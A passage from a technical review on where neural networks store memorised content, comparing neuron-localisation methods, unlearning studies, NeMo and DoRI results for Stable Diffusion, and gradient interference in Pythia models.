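σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the results are to those two ends. The method then stretches m̂ to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and cuts off whatever lies below 0 or above 1. With m = 9 and β = 0.5, for example, u = 0.5 gives 0.988, which becomes 1.085 after stretching and 1 after the cut. With u = 0.02 the result is 0.033, then −0.061, then 0.

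The penalty in Hard Concrete is the expected number of neurons that are not fully off. Because the masks are mostly 0 or 1 during training, the method can't simply turn every neuron down halfway. The final score is m/(1 + m), or 0.9 in the example.

Slimming took about 12 seconds per sequence on Pythia-6.9B and Hard Concrete about a minute. Chang and colleagues report that both are sensitive to settings such as λ. Another weakness is that the loss covers only the target sequence. A neuron that helps the model write any English sentence also helps it reproduce this one, so training may keep that neuron in the mask.

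### Two neurons that can replace each other

A small example shows how differently the methods treat redundancy. Suppose two neurons each have an activation of 1, and the output is correct when their sum, n₁ + n₂, is at least 1. Ablating either one leaves a sum of 1, so the output stays correct. Ablating both reduces the sum to 0 and makes the output incorrect. A third neuron also has an activation of 1 but doesn't affect the output.

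For methods that need a gradient, let the quality of the output be n₁ + n₂ up to a maximum of 1. If all three neurons are in the same layer and their outgoing weights have length 1, the scores are:

| Method | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-Out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Activation size | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, one neuron scaled | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, whole layer scaled | ½ | ½ | 0 |
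| Slimming | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Hard Concrete | near 1 | near 0 | near 0 |

Zero-Out gives both important neurons a score of zero. Activation size gives them high scores, but only because it scores every active neuron highly. When integrated gradients scale the whole layer, the quality improves until both activations reach ½ and then stays constant, so each neuron gets half the credit. If the two neurons were in different layers, both would score zero, as they do with Zero-Out.

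Slimming shrinks both masks equally until they sum to 1, and shrinking them further would harm the output. Hard Concrete's penalty counts neurons, so it can do better by keeping one of the two, selected by chance, and dropping the other. Ablating only the kept neuron would not stop the model from recalling the content, because the other neuron would still be there. Training a mask is a search for a small set of neurons that is sufficient for recall, but that set is not always necessary for it.

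Maini and colleagues' greedy search recomputes its scores after each removal, so it would find the second neuron once it had removed the first. But its scores would not identify the first, because the gradients for both neurons start at zero.

### Criteria for a good localisation

High scores alone don't show that a method has found the right neurons. Ablating the neurons it selects should stop the model from reproducing the target sequence, with little effect on other memorised sequences or ordinary text. It should also impair recall of the target much more than ablating the same number of random neurons in the same layers.

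The selected neurons have to be compared with random neurons from the same layers. Chang and colleagues found that ablating neurons in the lowest layer damaged all memorised sequences, and that every method selected mostly lower-layer neurons when it could select from any layer. Comparing these with random neurons from the whole network would make a method look better than it is. The researchers therefore took a fixed share of neurons from each layer, and excluded the lowest layer when deleting sequences.

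A stricter comparison uses neurons that the same method selected for a different target. Yona and colleagues made this comparison in the language model Qwen2.5-7B. They replaced a person's or place's name with "X" and gave that position the internal state of an average entity. They then switched on the single neuron located for the missing name. The correct answer was among the model's five most probable next tokens for 63.3% of 109 questions, compared with 1.8% when they switched on a neuron located for a different name.

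They also suppressed the located neurons. When they multiplied the neuron for Barack Obama by −3, a score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of 200 located neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind. However, multiplying by −3 reverses a neuron's signal instead of just removing it, so the result shows that the neuron has a strong and specific influence on recall, but not that recall fails without it. The effects were also weaker in the other six models, and recalling a fact is different from reproducing a passage word for word.

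The type of ablation can also matter. If a neuron has an activation of 5 on nearly all text, later layers may depend on that value, and setting it to zero can disrupt the model even though the neuron carries no information about the target. Setting it to its average would leave it at about 5 and avoid this false positive. Chang and colleagues tested only zero ablation.

### Planting a sentence in known weights

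Researchers don't normally know which neurons hold a memorised sequence, so they can't check a localisation method against the right answer. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking it against another localisation method would be circular, because agreement between two methods doesn't show that either is right.

Chang and colleagues tested the methods on content they had stored in known neurons. They used 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, because their models' training data could not contain these sentences. For each sentence they made a fresh copy of the model, picked 0.1% or 1% of the MLP neurons at random, and trained only those neurons' outgoing weights until the model had memorised the sentence. They then checked what share of the chosen neurons each method found.

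The models were GPT-2 (124 million and 1.5 billion parameters) and Pythia (2.8 and 6.9 billion). All five methods did far better than chance. With 0.1% of neurons planted and the top 0.1% in each layer selected, Hard Concrete found between 46% and 56% of the planted neurons, depending on the model, and Slimming found between 35% and 59%, compared with 0.1% for random selection. When Hard Concrete could select 0.5% of the neurons, it found 82% of the planted ones in the largest model.

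In ordinary training, every update can change all the weights, so the text a network memorises may not sit in a small random set of neurons. Planting a sentence may also make its neurons unusually easy to find. The methods found a larger share of the chosen neurons when Chang and colleagues planted a sentence in 0.1% of neurons rather than 1%, probably because each neuron then had to store more of the sentence.

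A planting test can also favour methods that resemble the planting procedure. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, forced four text classifiers to memorise wrong labels in two known layers out of twelve. Resetting and retraining layers, or swapping them with those of a model trained on correct labels, identified the right layers almost every time. Two other methods, one using gradient size and the other a classifier trained to recognise mislabelled examples from the activations, put a correct layer first just over 60% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. But Dankers and Titov caution that retraining and swapping work layer by layer, as their planting did, and may be less accurate on normally trained models.

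### Deleting naturally memorised text

For their second benchmark, Chang and colleagues collected text that models had memorised in ordinary training. They collected 505 sequences for each of the two Pythia models and 105 for the larger GPT-2. Each Pythia sequence had a 32-token prompt and a 48-token suffix, and the model had to predict at least 90% of the suffix correctly. The GPT-2 set included poems, speeches, software licences and the digits of pi.

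Neurons were located for one sequence at a time, and the top 0.1% or 0.5% in every layer except the lowest were ablated. In Pythia-6.9B, 0.5% is about 2,500 neurons in total. Accuracy was then measured as the share of suffix tokens the model predicts correctly when it sees the true text up to that point. This is much more lenient than the test for extractability, since a model with 40% accuracy would almost never produce all 48 tokens by itself.

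The table gives benchmark results for Pythia-2.8B, because Zero-Out was too slow for Chang and colleagues to run on Pythia-6.9B for either benchmark. The times, however, are for a single sequence on Pythia-6.9B. The planting column is for 0.1% of neurons planted and 0.1% selected. The last two columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after ablating 0.5% of neurons.

| Method | Time per sequence | Planted neurons found | Target sequence | Other memorised sequences |
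|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 1 minute | 48.5% | −53.2 | −10.5 |
| Slimming | 12 seconds | 48.3% | −45.1 | −7.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 43 minutes | 18.0% | −30.3 | −2.1 |
| Zero-Out | 8.5 hours | 16.5% | −25.9 | −2.5 |
| Activation size | 0.3 seconds | 21.6% | −25.5 | −6.1 |
| Random neurons | – | 0.1% | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Chang and colleagues conclude that the two benchmarks rank the methods consistently, with the masks first, Zero-Out and integrated gradients next, and activation size last. The masks lead on both benchmarks, and their advantage over integrated gradients was statistically significant in nearly all tests. The order of the other methods is less stable. When Chang and colleagues planted sentences in 0.1% of the neurons of each Pythia model, activation size found more of those neurons than integrated gradients did, with 34.0% compared with 29.3% in the larger model.

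Chang and colleagues think the masks do better because they consider many neurons together. Zero-Out's poor results fit this explanation. It measures the exact effect of ablating each neuron alone, but the neurons it picks are not the ones that do the most damage when ablated together. Redundancy would cause this, as in the example with two neurons. Ablating neurons across many layers also generally erased more of the target than ablating the same number in one layer, so some of the redundancy may be between layers.

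### Damage to other memorised text

The methods that most reduced accuracy on the target sequence also did the most damage to other text. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating 0.5% of neurons with Hard Concrete reduced accuracy by 57.7 points on the target and by 14.7 points on the other memorised sequences. Random ablation reduced accuracy by only 0.2 and 0.1 points. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so better predictions give a lower value. On ordinary text, it changed by 0.52 from an initial 5.24.

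This doesn't necessarily make Hard Concrete less selective than integrated gradients, because that method also erased more of the target. It is fairer to compare them where they damage the target roughly equally. In Pythia-2.8B, Hard Concrete with 0.1% of neurons reduced accuracy by 29.0 points on the target and 3.7 on other sequences, while integrated gradients with 0.5% reduced it by 30.3 and 2.1. With the same proportions of neurons in Pythia-6.9B, the reductions were 29.2 and 3.8 points for Hard Concrete, and 32.3 and 4.9 for integrated gradients. Neither method is consistently more selective, but Hard Concrete achieves a similar effect with a fifth of the neurons.

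Some of the damage spread to texts on related subjects. In GPT-2, ablating the neurons for one postal address also harmed other addresses, and similar damage occurred among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. A few neurons seemed to matter for both the order of the zodiac signs and the order of the planets. The methods may be picking the wrong neurons, or the model may use the same ones for related texts. The deletion benchmark can't distinguish these explanations. If the neurons are shared, even a perfect method could not find a set that affects only one address.

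### Later tests of the ranking

*Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) tested the same five methods on small four-layer models and found a different ranking. In one experiment, the models had memorised Wikipedia passages with random changes to some tokens. All five methods removed the memorised passages completely, but Zero-Out harmed the model's other predictions least, raising perplexity from 56.9 to 57.3, and Hard Concrete harmed them most, raising it to 69.9.

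In a model trained on number sequences, the activation size method removed every memorised error but reduced accuracy on new sequences from 97.0% to 87.4%. Hard Concrete left 9.1% of the errors but kept accuracy at 94.7%. None of the five methods worked on a language model that had learned to repeat one fixed token after a trigger. These results make it unlikely that one method is best everywhere, but they don't overturn the ranking for Pythia, because the models are tiny and the planted errors are unlike natural text.

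Sakarvadia and colleagues also found that ablating individual weights removed more memorised text from Pythia than ablating whole neurons. A neuron has thousands of weights, and some may help produce the memorised sequence while others are used for general processing. Whole neurons may therefore be too coarse a unit to ablate, even when the method for selecting them is good.

Related work on circuits, the sets of components that carry out a particular task, also supports learning masks. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, found that masks and attribution methods, including versions of integrated gradients, performed best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a competition based on MIB improved their results by combining several methods and by discarding components with unstable effects. Dai and colleagues' filter similarly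 keeps neurons that matter across many prompts. But the tasks in the benchmark and competition are not memorised passages, so the results support the ranking only indirectly.

### Why successful unlearning doesn't confirm a location

Some studies test a location by training only the weights there to forget the content, which is called unlearning. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) compared this with training randomly selected weights. It used two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and questions and answers about invented authors. Each method selected the outgoing weights of 10% of the MLP neurons.

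Choosing neurons at random worked at least as well as choosing them by activation size or by either of two methods designed for removal. In the 7-billion-parameter model, random neurons scored 0.582 on a combined measure of forgetting the target and retaining the rest, while the three methods scored between 0.508 and 0.542. The methods might have picked the wrong neurons, so Lee and colleagues also planted the content in a known 10% of neurons. Training those neurons to forget was no better than training a different, random 10%, and the differences were not statistically significant for any of the four unlearning procedures they tried.

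Training can evidently suppress content by changing neurons that don't store it. Successful unlearning is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right neurons, and getting the same result with random neurons doesn't prove that it has found the wrong ones. Chang and colleagues used ablation for this reason. It is a better test because it can only remove a neuron's contribution, whereas training can give the neuron a new function.

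The right location may still matter for whether content stays forgotten. Boglioni and colleagues planted the personal details of invented people in known individual weights of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Unlike Chang and colleagues, they mixed in ordinary text that could update all the weights, which is closer to normal training. They then scored unlearning methods by how well each method's weight changes distinguished the weights holding the planted details from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, while a version given the locations of those weights scored 0.915.

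After further training on other people's details, the model leaked the fewest email addresses when unlearning had used the known weights. But for phone and driving-licence numbers, this method was no more resistant than the best existing one. The two methods also used different training objectives, so knowing the location may not fully explain the advantage for email addresses.

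## How concentrated memorised content is in text and image generators

An image classifier that has memorised a wrong label only has to pick one class out of ten. A language model that reproduces a software licence has to get dozens of tokens right in a row, and an image generator has to reproduce an entire picture. Generators might therefore have no counterpart to the five or so neurons that Maini and colleagues found in classifiers. Several groups have looked for such neurons, and their results seem to conflict. Some trace a memorised image to a single neuron, while others conclude that memorised content is spread throughout the model.

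Part of the conflict comes from treating three claims as one. Suppose a model stops reproducing an image after someone switches off four of its neurons. This could mean that:

- the model *needs* those neurons to recall the image from its usual prompt;
- the neurons *store* the image, so no other input can bring it back;
- the neurons are *reserved* for the image, so switching them off harms nothing else.

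The experiment shows only that these neurons are needed to reproduce the memorised content. They may store the content or only help retrieve it, just as a library book can become unavailable because it was destroyed or because its catalogue entry was deleted. To test whether the neurons store the content, researchers have to look for it by another route. To test whether the neurons are used only for that content, they have to check the model's other outputs.

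### Which layers matter for memorised text

Dankers and Titov repeated the wrong-label experiment with text. They further trained four small language models, each with 12 layers, on 12 classification tasks, such as recognising the topic of a news article, with 15% of the labels changed at random. They then replaced layers of the network with the corresponding layers from a network trained on the correct labels, and counted how many of the wrong labels it no longer produced.

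Replacing a single layer, even the most important one, usually removed fewer than 15% of the wrong labels. In the two tasks that Dankers and Titov describe in detail, removing all of them meant replacing 7 to 10 neighbouring layers. The early layers generally mattered most. In every task, replacing the bottom six layers stopped the network from moving mislabelled texts towards their assigned class, while replacing the top six did so in only a few. Later layers contributed more in tasks where the model did well on new examples.

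These results count against the view that networks memorise in their last layers, but each label could still depend on a few critical neurons. Dankers and Titov replaced whole layers and analysed the mislabelled texts as a group. If five neurons in five different layers held each label, replacing one layer would remove only part of it.

Lower layers also stand out when a model has memorised text word for word. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) studied GPT-Neo 125M, a 12-layer language model with public training data. It compared 442 paragraphs that the model continued exactly for 50 tokens with about 12,400 that it continued correctly for at most 10 tokens. The memorised paragraphs had smaller gradients overall, because the model already predicted them well, but more of the gradient was in the lower layers.

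They then trained the model to forget memorised paragraphs while changing only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. This removed more of the memorised text than changing all the weights, and did less damage to other paragraphs. Changing a random 0.1% didn't work. However, a small change to a weight with a large gradient has a large effect on the loss, so changing these weights is an efficient way to suppress a paragraph whether or not they store it.

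The layers that matter most for memorised text also vary between models. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) compared 20 models from six families. They replaced the output of one attention head at a time with the average of the other heads in its layer, and checked how far the model departed from the memorised text. The pattern of important layers was similar within a family, whatever the model's size, but differed between families. A result from GPT-Neo alone is therefore weak evidence about language models in general.

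### Recall that relies on general language ability

A model that recites a passage also uses the grammar and common phrases it has learned. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, measured how much this contributes. They continued training two copies of each partly trained Pythia model on the same data, except that the data for one copy also included a set of new passages at regular intervals. The other copy was the control.

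In the smallest model, the control correctly predicted about 25% of the tokens in the passages that the other copy had memorised, so those tokens required no memorisation. General ability also made memorising easier, since later checkpoints memorised longer stretches than earlier ones after the same number of repetitions. Passages with shuffled tokens were harder to memorise than the originals in all but one of the models tested.

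For the remaining tokens, Huang and colleagues copied activations from the memorising model into the control while both processed the same prompt. This could make the control produce the next one or two memorised tokens, but almost never four. The activations at any one layer therefore don't contain the whole passage in a form the control can read out. The memorising model has to use its own weights again to produce later tokens.

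To find out which layers had changed, they compared what happens when the control receives a layer's finished output with what happens when it receives only the input and computes the output with its own weights:

R = (p_in − p_none) / (p_out − p_none)

Each p is the share of cases in which the control produces the memorised next token. The control receives the layer's output for p_out, its input for p_in and neither for p_none. If the three shares are 60%, 40% and 10%, R is 30/50, or 0.6. This means that the control's own weights at that layer raise the share above p_none by 60% as much as the memorising model's weights do.

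R was above 0.5 for most attention and MLP layers. It was about 0.3 for the MLPs in layers 1 and 3 and the attention in layers 1 and 4, where Huang and colleagues think the model probably stores some of the memorised information. They take the higher values elsewhere as a sign that recall mostly reuses general computations.

But a layer that had learned nothing from the passages would have an R of 1, so values between 0.5 and 1 suggest that many other layers had also changed a little. This is good evidence that the passages aren't stored in a single place, at least in a model with 160 million parameters. It doesn't show how many neurons matter within each layer.

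Huang and colleagues also argue that many memorised tokens do not depend on the prompt; a closing bracket, for example, may depend only on the opening bracket before it. When they replaced the activations at one position in the prompt with those from random text, the model often still produced the right token. This argument is weaker, because two positions might carry the same information. Replacing one at a time would miss this, just as ablating one neuron at a time misses neurons that can compensate for each other.

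The comparison of 20 models gives more direct evidence that memorised passages share components. For each memorised example, Chen and colleagues listed the 20% of attention heads that mattered most. They measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of heads on both by the number on at least one. Within one domain, such as code, average overlap ranged from 58% to 97%, depending on the model. Between domains it ranged from 14% to 52%, compared with about 11% for random lists.

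So these heads are not specific to single passages. They may not be specific to memorisation either. The lists cover only memorised text, so a head that the model needs for writing any code would also rank highly. Chen and colleagues suggest that a few heads matter for memorisation in every domain, but such heads made up at most 4.7% of the total, and the largest Pythia model and the two larger StarCoder models had none.

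### Small triggers for long passages

Although recall draws on much of the model, a small change to the prompt can sometimes stop it. When Stoehr and colleagues replaced the word "email" in one paragraph's prompt with a random token, the model reproduced 45 fewer tokens of the continuation, even though the word was about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt. Replacing distinctive words like this often had the largest effect.

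Attention head 2 in layer 1, a low layer, focused more on tokens that were rarer in the training data, with a correlation of −0.97 between attention and frequency rank. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may combine a paragraph's rare words into a signature and use it to look up the rest. If so, the head helps the model find the paragraph rather than storing it.

The evidence that recall depends on this head is indirect. The head had the largest gradients, but other components stood out when Stoehr and colleagues swapped activations between original and altered prompts. They also measured the head's preference for rare tokens on all their paragraphs, most of which the model had not memorised, so the head can't be reserved for memorised text.

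In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) looked for a trigger in the connections of the same model. They treated the model as a network in which each connection, or edge, carries the output of one attention head or MLP to a later one. They searched separately for the edges that start recall and those that continue it.

To study how recitation starts, they shortened the prompts for memorised Wikipedia sentences until the model no longer followed the original text. They paired each shortened prompt with a similar one after which the model chose the memorised next token but did not go on to recite a memorised text. To study how recitation continues, they added either the memorised next token or the model's own choice to the same prompt. In both cases, they swapped activations between the two prompts and looked for the smallest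 set of edges that accounted for at least 85% of the difference in the model's output.

The smallest set of edges for starting recall had 141 edges, and the smallest for continuing it had 14, or 0.43% and 0.04% of all edges. Disrupting the 141 edges also made the model much worse at continuing memorised sentences, reducing its accuracy on the next memorised token from 97% to 12%. The edges for continuing recall were much less effective at starting it.

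These numbers make recall look more concentrated than it is. The two prompts in a pair share most of their processing, and the method finds only the edges that carry the difference. In one pair, the prompts describe a person as either "a Pakistani field" (the start of "field hockey player") or "a Pakistani politician". The 14 edges may do little more than pass along information about the last word.

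Other tests by Lasy and colleagues support this reading. When they replaced activations with zeros or averages instead of activations from the paired prompt, the small sets of edges performed poorly. By some other measures of success, starting recall took between 1,923 and 5,614 edges, or up to 17% of the model. Their published examples are also mostly formulaic biographies of athletes, which a model can partly complete without having memorised them.

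Lasy and colleagues suggest that a compact circuit triggers recall while the stored text is spread more widely. Their own experiments mainly concern the trigger. They base the claim about storage on Stoehr and colleagues' finding that memorised paragraphs are hard to change.

Yona and colleagues found neurons for people and places in Qwen2.5-7B, which are the clearest case of a compact trigger in a language model. Of the neurons they located for 200 names, 99% were in the first six of the model's 28 layers. The neuron for Barack Obama also responded to most misspellings of the name, and the one for Paris responded to the city's name in other languages.

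A person's neuron adds the same pattern to the model's activations whatever the question about that person, so later layers have to pick out the relevant fact. Yona and colleagues therefore describe these neurons as access points to facts that the model stores elsewhere. Some neurons also serve more than one name, and their list gives one for both Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and another for both Troy and Helen of Troy.

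This finding doesn't carry over directly to memorised passages. Many texts mention Obama's birthplace and many questions can ask for it, so a model benefits from a neuron that responds to his name in any context. A passage memorised in one exact wording has no such name, although a combination of rare words may play a similar role.

### How NeMo finds neurons in an image generator

The strongest claims that single neurons hold memorised content come from image generators. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise that its trainers added to images. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step. Stable Diffusion, a widely studied model of this kind, first turns the prompt into numbers called a text embedding. Cross-attention layers then let each part of the developing picture draw information from the prompt's words. The value layer within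 each cross-attention layer determines what information each word contributes.

In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) searched the value layers of Stable Diffusion v1.4 for neurons responsible for memorised images, using 500 prompts known to reproduce training images. In *verbatim* memorisation, the model reproduces the same training image almost exactly, whatever noise it starts from. In *template* memorisation, it reproduces a composition but varies some details, as it does for several phone-case prompts.

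Their search, NeMo, works in three stages:

1. It scores how strongly the model has memorised the image. The model runs only the first denoising step from ten different noise images x. For each one, NeMo computes δ = ε(x, y) − x, where y is the text embedding and ε is the predicted noise. With a memorised prompt, the differences δ look alike because the model is already heading for the same picture. The score is the highest similarity between any two of them, and values above 0.428 count as memorised.
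2. It collects candidate neurons. For each neuron, it computes z = (a − μ)/σ, which compares the activation a with the neuron's mean μ and standard deviation σ on ordinary prompts. It switches off all neurons with a z above 5 or below −5. If the score is still too high, it lowers this limit by 0.25, adds the most active neurons in each layer, and tries again.
3. It switches the candidates back on, first one layer at a time and then one neuron at a time. If the score stays below the threshold, NeMo drops those neurons from the set.

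The third stage reduces the median number of neurons from 26.5 to 4 for verbatim images and from 674.5 to 21 for templates. It also keeps some redundant neurons that simpler methods miss. If two neurons can replace each other and both are off, switching on either one brings the image back, so NeMo keeps both. But NeMo can find only the neurons that respond to the prompt it is testing.

Five or fewer neurons were enough for about two-thirds of the verbatim images, and a single neuron was enough for 28 of them. Switching the neurons off reduced a measure of similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off random neurons from the same layers reduced it only to 0.80. So the model needs these few neurons to recall the image from its original prompt.

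These neurons are much less likely to store the image. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, one of them has 768 incoming weights, while the model represents a picture internally with 16,384 numbers. Hintersdorf and colleagues write that the neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the network carry it out. Their summary is less cautious and calls single neurons "responsible for memorizing particular training samples".

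The same neuron can also be involved in memorising several images. One neuron associated with pictures of people and another associated with podcast covers were together involved in 17% of the verbatim cases. Switching off as many as 750 of the neurons found by NeMo had no clear effect on the average quality of other pictures, but that average could hide damage to a few kinds of picture, such as new podcast covers.

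The counts varied much more for templates. About 30% of these prompts involved five or fewer neurons, but about a third involved 50 or more. Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest that this is because the pictures vary more. The evidence that the ablation worked is also weaker for templates. Template images had little measured similarity to the training image even before the researchers switched the neurons off, so the test was how much the picture changed afterwards, and a changed picture could still contain the template.

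Measures that score a whole picture have a more general problem with partial copies. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention*, found that existing methods for detecting memorisation did much worse when the model had memorised only part of an image. In the last denoising step, attention to the prompt's final token was unusually strong in the memorised regions, so they could be located. NeMo's score, by contrast, combines the memorised and new parts of a picture.

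### Bringing the images back

If the neurons only trigger the copying, another input might still produce the image after their removal. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Finding DoRI*, tested this, with several of the researchers behind NeMo among them. They permanently switched off the neurons that NeMo had found for an image and then adjusted the text embedding, leaving the model's weights unchanged:

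y ← y − η ∇L(x, y)

Here x is the memorised image, y is the embedding, η is the learning rate, and L is the model's error in predicting noise added to the image. Each update makes the embedding better at guiding the model towards that image. The search starts from the original prompt's embedding and makes 50 updates.

Wanda, a second method tested in the same way, removes about 1% of the weights in some of the model's fully connected layers. The table gives the share of images that the model reproduced in at least one of ten attempts.

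| Model and images | Original prompt | After the embedding search |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model, memorised images | 98% | – |
| After NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| After Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Unmodified model, other training images | 0% | 0% |

The last row is essential because the search uses the image itself. A long enough search could put enough information into the embedding for the model to draw a picture it had never memorised. Similarly, searching for a short prompt could make a language model produce even a sentence written after its training ended.

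Kowalczuk and colleagues found that reliably reproducing an arbitrary image took more than 500 updates. After NeMo, a single update brought back 73% of the memorised images. The model must therefore have retained most of the information about them, and NeMo had only stopped the original prompts from producing them.

Many other embeddings can also trigger a memorised image. Kowalczuk and colleagues started the search for one such image from 100 random embeddings, and all of them led to the image. The successful embeddings remained far apart. The search still succeeded when the researchers removed additional neurons for each new embedding. NeMo had evidently found the neurons for one trigger, while many other triggers used different neurons.

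They go further and conclude that images are not stored in a small set of weights. One argument is that different embeddings for the same image produced activations about as varied as those for different images. Another is that NeMo and Wanda selected different weights depending on the embedding. However, they compared the activations during the first denoising step, when the picture has hardly formed. Very different inputs could still lead to the same stored content in later steps. The variation is good evidence that many routes lead to the same image, but it doesn't show how compactly the image is stored.

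Two further results suggest that storage is broad, or at least overlaps with general ability. Removing 10% of the weights with Wanda, instead of 1%, did remove the memorised images, but it substantially damaged the model's other pictures. Training all the model's weights to produce different pictures in response to the new embeddings reduced the share of memorised images the search could recover to 2%, without harming the quality of other pictures. A method that trained only a small set of added weights failed.

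Even this success doesn't prove that the content is gone, because Kowalczuk and colleagues tested the model with the same kind of search they had trained it to resist. A different kind of search might still find the images.

Language models have the same problem. Huang and colleagues tested three ways of making GPT-Neo 125M forget memorised passages, two that train the model and one that switches off neurons. They then made about 1,000 variants of each prompt by lengthening it, shortening it or replacing a word with a similar one. After the two training methods, the model could still reproduce 50 tokens of 22% of the passages when given the original prompt, and of 56% when given the best variant.

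The comparison slightly favours the variants, since some contain up to 20 more tokens of the passage. But a model can't produce 50 correct tokens by chance, so these passages were still in the model. Switching off neurons worked better against the variants. The average match rose only from 4 tokens to 14 when the prompts became longer or shorter, and to 11 when words changed. However, the model often responded with repetitive text, so it may still have contained the passages but been too damaged to produce them.

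### Why the counts differ

The studies also count very different things. A neuron in a value layer is much smaller than a convolutional channel, and both are tiny compared with an attention head. Converting the counts into weights gives a rough comparison:

| Study | Memorised content | Units | Approximate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hintersdorf and colleagues | Verbatim image | 4 value neurons | 3,000 |
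| Maini and colleagues | Wrong label | 5 channels | 11,500 |
| Stoehr and colleagues | Paragraph | 1 attention head | 200,000 |
| Chang and colleagues | Passage | 2,500 MLP neurons | 20 million |

The figure for Maini and colleagues assumes layers with 256 input channels, and the one for Chang and colleagues is for Pythia-6.9B. One attention head in GPT-Neo has about 17 times as many weights as the five channels, so tracing memorisation to "one head" is much less precise than it sounds. The table omits the edges that Lasy and colleagues counted because edges have no weights of their own.

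The type of content also affects how easily it can be suppressed. An experimenter can change a memorised label by lowering the score of one class until another class scores higher. In an image generator, the prompt influences the picture through the cross-attention layers, so a few neurons there can block that influence even if the picture depends on the rest of the network. A language model has no separate layers for bringing in the prompt. It processes the prompt and the continuation with the same layers, and it can return to the memorised text at each new token.

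The same damage can look large or small depending on how a study measures recall. If an ablation leaves a model with a 95% chance of getting each token right, and the errors are independent, the model will reproduce all 50 tokens of a passage only about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08). The ablated neurons then look crucial under the extractability test, but not under Chang and colleagues' more lenient measure, which would still give 95%.

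Studies also disagree about whether memorised text withstands disturbance better than other text, possibly because they used different kinds of disturbance. Stoehr and colleagues found that memorised paragraphs survived the replacement of a single prompt token better than other paragraphs did. Chen and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the activations in the first layer, and found that later layers corrected for it less well when the text was memorised. A prompt usually contains several clues to a memorised passage, so replacing one token often does no harm, whereas noise in the first layer affects every clue at once.

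## How updates on other data erase a memorised example

Ordinary training can make a network lose a memorised example by accident, as ablation does deliberately. Each update changes weights that the network also uses to reproduce earlier examples. When updates on other data cause this loss, researchers call it interference. Whether an update interferes depends largely on its direction, which researchers have now measured for text memorised by the Pythia models. It is harder to tell whether a model still stores text that it has stopped reproducing.

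### The effect of one update

Suppose a network has memorised an example x, and an update on other data subtracts a small step u from the weights. If gₓ is the gradient of the loss on x, that loss changes by approximately

ℓ(θ − u; x) − ℓ(θ; x) ≈ −gₓ · u

The dot is the inner product, which multiplies the two numbers for each weight and adds up the results. In plain gradient descent, an update on another example z has u = η g_z, so the change is −η gₓ · g_z. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on z lowers the loss on x and reinforces the memory. If they point in opposite directions, training on z raises the loss on x and erodes the memory. If they are perpendicular, training on z makes almost no difference.

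For example, take a network with two weights, a and b, whose loss on the memorised example is ½(a + b − 2)². At a = 1 and b = 0.5, the loss is 0.125 and the gradient is (−0.5, −0.5). With a learning rate of 0.1, updates on three other examples would have these effects:

| Gradient of the other example | New weights | Predicted change in loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), opposing | (0.9, 0.4) | +0.10 | +0.12 |
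| (1, −1), orthogonal | (0.9, 0.6) | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −1), aligned | (1.1, 0.6) | −0.10 | −0.08 |

All three updates move the weights equally far. The orthogonal update does no harm to the memorised example because the rise in b makes up for the fall in a.

The predictions are slightly off because the gradient changes during the step. This error matters most for a perfectly memorised example. At a = b = 1, the loss and the gradient are both zero, so the formula gives no change in loss for any update. But lowering a by 0.2 raises the loss to 0.02. The formula becomes exact if gₓ is replaced by the average gradient along the step. Here the gradient goes from (0, 0) to (−0.2, −0.2), so its average is (−0.1, −0.1). With u = (0.2, 0), the formula then gives +0.02, which matches the actual increase.

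Small effects add up much faster if they all have the same sign. If each of 10,000 updates raises the loss by 0.0001, the total is 1. If the changes have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically around 0.01.

The same reasoning shows which examples are likely to interfere with each other. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, apply it to a single layer that multiplies its input k by a matrix of weights. After one update on example b, the layer's output for example a changes by

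−η (k_b · k_a) δ_b

where δ_b is the gradient of b's loss with respect to the layer's output. If the inputs k_a and k_b don't overlap, for instance because they activate different neurons, the update leaves a's output unchanged. Some training methods exploit this by shielding chosen neurons from other data.

### Measuring interference in Pythia

Eichin and colleagues applied the exact version of the formula to six Pythia models with between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They divided each AdamW step into the contributions of the individual training sequences, the running average of earlier gradients, and weight decay. A contribution u changes the loss on a sequence by

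−Φ · u = −‖Φ‖ ‖u‖ cos(Φ, u)

Φ is the average gradient along the step. Its length ‖Φ‖ measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in the weights, ‖u‖ is the size of the contribution, and the cosine measures how well Φ and u align. For example, with a sensitivity of 2, a size of 0.1 and an alignment of −0.3, the loss rises by 0.06.

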